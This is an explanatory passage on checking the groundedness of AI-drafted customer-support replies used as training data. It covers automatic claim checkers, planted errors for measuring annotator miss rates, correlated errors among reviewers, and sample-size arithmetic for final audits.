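An automatic groundedness checker is a program, usually a language model, that tests whether a document supports a reply. It can split the reply into claims and test each one against the document, as FactScore did in the television experiment. The checking prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for evaluating company question-answering, also tells the checker to record the passage that supports each claim and to count partial support as half:

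score = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / all claims

Under the invented shop policy, the reply "You have 30 days, and return postage is free" contains one supported and one unsupported claim, so it scores 0.5. A long reply can score well despite a false claim, so a company choosing training data should reject any reply with a failed claim. The prompt also includes an instruction to accept common knowledge without evidence, which is risky for support data because the checker can mistake an assumption about what companies usually offer for common knowledge.

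Splitting a reply into claims does not always help. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* that four models detected errors in summaries slightly better when they reasoned freely about the whole text than when they first listed its claims. Hobbs and Hinson, however, saw a benefit on long news articles with summaries of several sentences. Their system, which combines three models and checks claims in parts, caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models alone caught 21.

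The most useful accuracy figures separate missed errors from false alarms. Those in the table come from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who sell their checker, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026). The 29% follows from other figures that Chen and colleagues published.

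| Checker | What it judged | Unsupported content caught | Supported content wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson's system | Claims from 11 datasets | 77% | 18% |
| One of its models alone | The same claims | 67% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 2,700 RAG replies | 78% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Chen and colleagues | Answers from documents, some very long | 82% | about 29% |

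These checkers are not clearly worse than people. Chen and colleagues found that trained annotators working alone were right about 77% of the time, and a language model's labels 74.9% of the time. Checking can also take little compute. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a model with only a billion parameters that scored 78.1 on the same 11 datasets, compared with 79.5 for Hobbs and Hinson's system. The score averages the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims kept.

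A company that runs its own drafting model may not need a separate checker. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the drafting model's attention, a record of which earlier words the model draws on as it writes. The detector adds less than 8% to the work of generating a reply and can stop a bad draft partway through.

With the fine-tuned detector's error rates, screening the 10,000 drafts would catch 628 of the 800 faulty ones and miss 172. It would also flag about 920 sound drafts, so only four in ten flagged drafts would be faulty. False alarms are more common in long replies. If a checker wrongly flags 18% of supported claims, each independently, it will flag 63% of sound replies that contain five claims.

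The team should replace flagged drafts with new ones or have people write those replies. Dropping the questions would remove many of the hardest ones from the dataset.

Screening could also make annotators miss a larger share of faulty drafts, because only about 2% of the drafts that pass are faulty. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a visual-search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. If annotators' miss rate rose from 40% to 60% for a similar reason, 103 faulty replies would remain instead of 69, which is still far fewer than the 320 left without screening.

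### What the checker and the drafting model both believe

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the most common kind of error their four models missed was true information that the source did not contain. For example, one article mentioned a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary correctly named the asteroid as Ryugu. Such additions are consistent with what the model learned in training. When the researchers replaced them with similar false ones, the checker caught 88.1% of the replacements.

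A checker can share the drafting model's assumptions. If both were trained on similar text, for example, both may treat free return postage as the norm. The company can test for this by giving the checker documents whose rules differ from common practice, such as a policy that makes customers pay for returns, paired with replies that state the usual rule.

Many of the false alarms occurred because the models failed to make a simple deduction. In others, the models flagged details that the summary had left out, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary contained. A checker that does this might flag a correct 30-day answer for not mentioning receipts.

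Checkers make more errors of both kinds on long documents. Chen and colleagues measured checkers with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. The language-model judge's F1 was 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for texts over 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words). A fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Giving the checker only the relevant section of a manual may therefore help, if somebody has found the right section.

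### A source passage for each claim

In the next step, the annotator attaches a sentence from the reference document to every claim she keeps. She can't do this for a claim of free postage, because the shop's policy doesn't mention it. If the draft says 60 days, she has to look at the sentence that says 30. Software can check that the attached text appears in the document, but a person or a checker still has to judge whether it supports the claim. This step won't catch a condition the draft leaves out, because it only covers claims the draft makes.

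If each claim takes 20 seconds and a reply contains three claims, the step adds about 167 hours for every 10,000 replies. These times are guesses, because nobody seems to have timed or tested the requirement for support replies.

The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people searched the web to judge the accuracy of AI-written sentences. An AI checker had given low-confidence verdicts on 280 of these sentences. Some people saw only the checker's search results and quoted evidence, while others also saw its reasoning and verdict.

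Showing people only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised people, evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the checker's confidence, reduced overall accuracy.

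Annotators could rely too much on a checker, just as they do on a draft. A team can reduce this risk by showing annotators only the passages and saving the checker's verdicts for later steps. Annotators who know that software has screened every draft may still review less carefully, which is one reason to keep some drafts with known faults in the queue.

### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

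A team can estimate its miss rate by slipping drafts with known faults in among the ordinary ones. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Suppose that annotators check 200 planted faults and miss 80:

miss rate = 80 / 200 = 0.40

95% confidence interval = 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) = 0.40 ± 0.07

The miss rate is therefore probably between 33% and 47%. With 800 real faults, about 266 to 374 remain. With only 50 planted faults, the margin would be 14 percentage points instead of 7. The formula is unreliable when people miss very few faults or nearly all of them. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, works better in those cases.

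The interval is also valid only if the results are independent. If ten annotators each check 20 of the faults and some are much more careful than others, the true uncertainty is larger. Twenty faults are too few to judge one annotator. Someone who misses eight has an estimated miss rate of 40%, plus or minus 21 percentage points.

Planting errors can improve checking as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the task included another 50 displays with feedback, half or all of which contained a T, depending on the version. When people looked for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Annotators who meet only planted wrong numbers may likewise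 get better at checking numbers but not at noticing invented services.

The 200 planted faults in the example would only slightly increase how often annotators see a fault, from 8% to just under 10%. In the experiment where every extra display contained a T, the overall share of displays with a T rose from 10% to 25%. A small planted set can therefore measure the miss rate without reducing it much.

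A larger set of planted errors is not an obvious substitute for a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared having two people check each image with having one person check it along with many planted targets, for the same total workload. The researchers found no convincing evidence that planting made people better at distinguishing targets from other images. With the more realistic images, planting led people to report more real targets but also to raise more false alarms. A similarly suspicious annotator might delete sound content.

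### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The estimated miss rate will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. They can be much easier for software to detect. In Chen and colleagues, a fine-tuned detector scored an F1 of 0.996 on false answers that a model had written on request, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two sets of natural errors. The gap may be smaller for human annotators, because the artificial errors looked similar to natural ones to people.

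People can notice some artificial errors because they fit poorly with the surrounding text. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers, then had people rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Teo and colleagues also varied how central each contradiction was to the paper, and automatic review systems found the central ones more often. A support team could also vary how central its planted errors are, putting some in a reply's main answer and others in a minor condition.

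The most realistic errors to plant are real ones from the company's own drafts. A set of these will still be biased towards errors that somebody has already found, so the team should look for them in a careful audit instead of collecting only those that annotators report. The planted errors should include missing important conditions and additions that are true but unsupported. Before training, the team also has to remove any planted errors that annotators left uncorrected, or the check will add false replies to the data.

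### Some replies without a draft

To measure how the drafts affect the data, the team can randomly select some questions for annotators to answer without a draft. The same annotators should handle both kinds of question, with the same documents and later checks. Any differences in time and quality beyond chance then come from the drafts. Researchers have used such comparison groups in experiments, but the two IBM projects had none.

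Writing replies without drafts takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label the emotions in short texts when they worked without a model's suggestions. If a reply takes four minutes with a draft and six without, writing 500 replies without drafts adds about 17 hours.

Suppose an audit of 500 replies from each group finds 16 faulty replies with drafts and five without:

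difference = 3.2% − 1.0% = 2.2 percentage points

95% confidence interval = 2.2 ± 1.96 × √[(3.2 × 96.8 + 1.0 × 99.0) / 500] = 2.2 ± 1.8 percentage points

The drafts probably did some harm, which could be between 0.4 and 4.0 points. Similar fault rates in two groups of 500 don't rule out a small difference. A team may also find that drafts help, since the eye doctors' edited drafts were rated higher than answers written from scratch. Human-written replies can be ungrounded, as most were in Wizard of Wikipedia.

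### Why two reviewers are not two independent checks

The figure of 128 faulty replies in the illustration assumes that a second reviewer catches 60% of the faults that the annotator missed. The faults that the annotator missed are likely to be the hard ones. If half of the 800 faults are easy, with a miss rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 70%, the average miss rate is still 40%.

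| Faults left | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| After the annotator | 40 | 280 | 320 |
| After the second reviewer | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The second reviewer leaves 200 faulty replies, although she is as careful as the annotator and the two never influence each other.

Overlapping errors can make a majority vote less accurate, as data from Jain and colleagues show. Individuals without AI help judged 75.1% of sentences correctly. If five such people made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, from an average of 5.5 people per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time.

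Showing both reviewers the same draft adds another source of shared error, because they read a fluent answer before forming their own and it leads them to look at the same part of the document. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, three or more of five annotators chose 81% to 87% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested, so even a clear majority did not reflect independent judgments.

The second reviewer should therefore not see the draft or the record of edits. This is not enough if the annotator left the draft unchanged, because the finished reply is then identical to it. A stronger method is to give the reviewer the question and the document before the reply. For the invented shop, she might note "30 days, nothing about postage" and then open the reply. She would notice both a wrong number and an unsupported offer, and her notes could also reveal an omission. This order is a recommendation that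 nobody seems to have tested on support replies.

Even without notes, a review takes a lot of time. In the IBM production project, it took about as long as an outside annotator needed to write a conversation. A company that can't review every reply could review those about money, deadlines and eligibility, plus a random share of the rest.

### Filtering the finished replies

Running a checker again on the finished replies may catch unsupported claims that annotators added or failed to remove. The checker used for screening would mostly repeat its earlier verdicts on unchanged text, so a different one is better, though it may not behave very differently in practice.

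Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better. They summarise the overlap with this formula:

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten small open models and prompt variations had an error correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different developers were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges and made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

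*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models that give a probability instead of text, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model. None of these comparisons specifically tested whether replies were grounded in a company document, so a team should measure how much errors overlap on its own labelled replies.

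Filtering also removes sound replies. A checker that flags 10% of them would discard nearly 1,000 from this dataset, perhaps including many that correctly say the document has no answer. Having a person review flagged replies keeps more of the data.

Jain and colleagues tested a related division of work. They accepted the AI checker's verdict when it was confident and used people's majority verdict for the other 280 of 1,918 sentences. This method was right 89.3% of the time, or 91.3% when the people also saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. The method saves a lot of human work, but nobody reviews the checker's confident mistakes.

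The next table shows how much shared errors could matter over the whole process. It starts with 800 faulty drafts and assumes that replacements for flagged drafts are sound. The first screening uses the detector's measured miss rate of 21.5%, and the other rates are invented.

| Step | Miss rate if independent | Faults left | Miss rate if errors overlap | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 21.5% | 172 | 21.5% | 172 |
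| Annotator | 40% | 69 | 60% | 103 |
| Second reviewer | 40% | 28 | 70% | 72 |
| Final filter | 21.5% | 6 | 80% | 58 |

If the team multiplied the miss rates from separate tests of each step, it would estimate that six faulty replies remain, but there could be nearly ten times as many. The team therefore has to measure how many remain.

### Auditing a random sample

For the final audit, an expert checks a random sample of the finished replies against their full documents. The expert should not have worked on these replies before. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of finding no faults in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

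p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 300 replies, p is about 1%. If a sample of this size has no faulty replies, we can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 100 faulty replies among the 10,000. If the process had left 58 faulty replies, as in the example with overlapping errors, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 17% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the expert notices every fault. If she misses 40% of them, the sample shows only that the rate of faults she can detect is below 1%, and the true rate could be almost 1.7%. Two people who check the sample separately and then discuss their differences will find more faults, though they may still miss some. At five minutes per reply, the audit takes each person 25 hours.

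If the audit finds three faults in 300 replies, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. Correcting only those three barely changes the dataset. The team should record whether each fault came from the draft or the annotator and which checks missed it. If the same false claim appears in several replies, the team can search the whole dataset for it.

A random sample with no faults can also miss a serious problem with one policy. If 200 of the 10,000 replies concern maternity leave, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Finding no faults in those six is compatible with a fault rate as high as 39% among maternity leave replies. A company that needs assurance about this policy has to sample those replies separately. It would have to check around 60 of them and find no faults to show that their fault rate is below about 5%.
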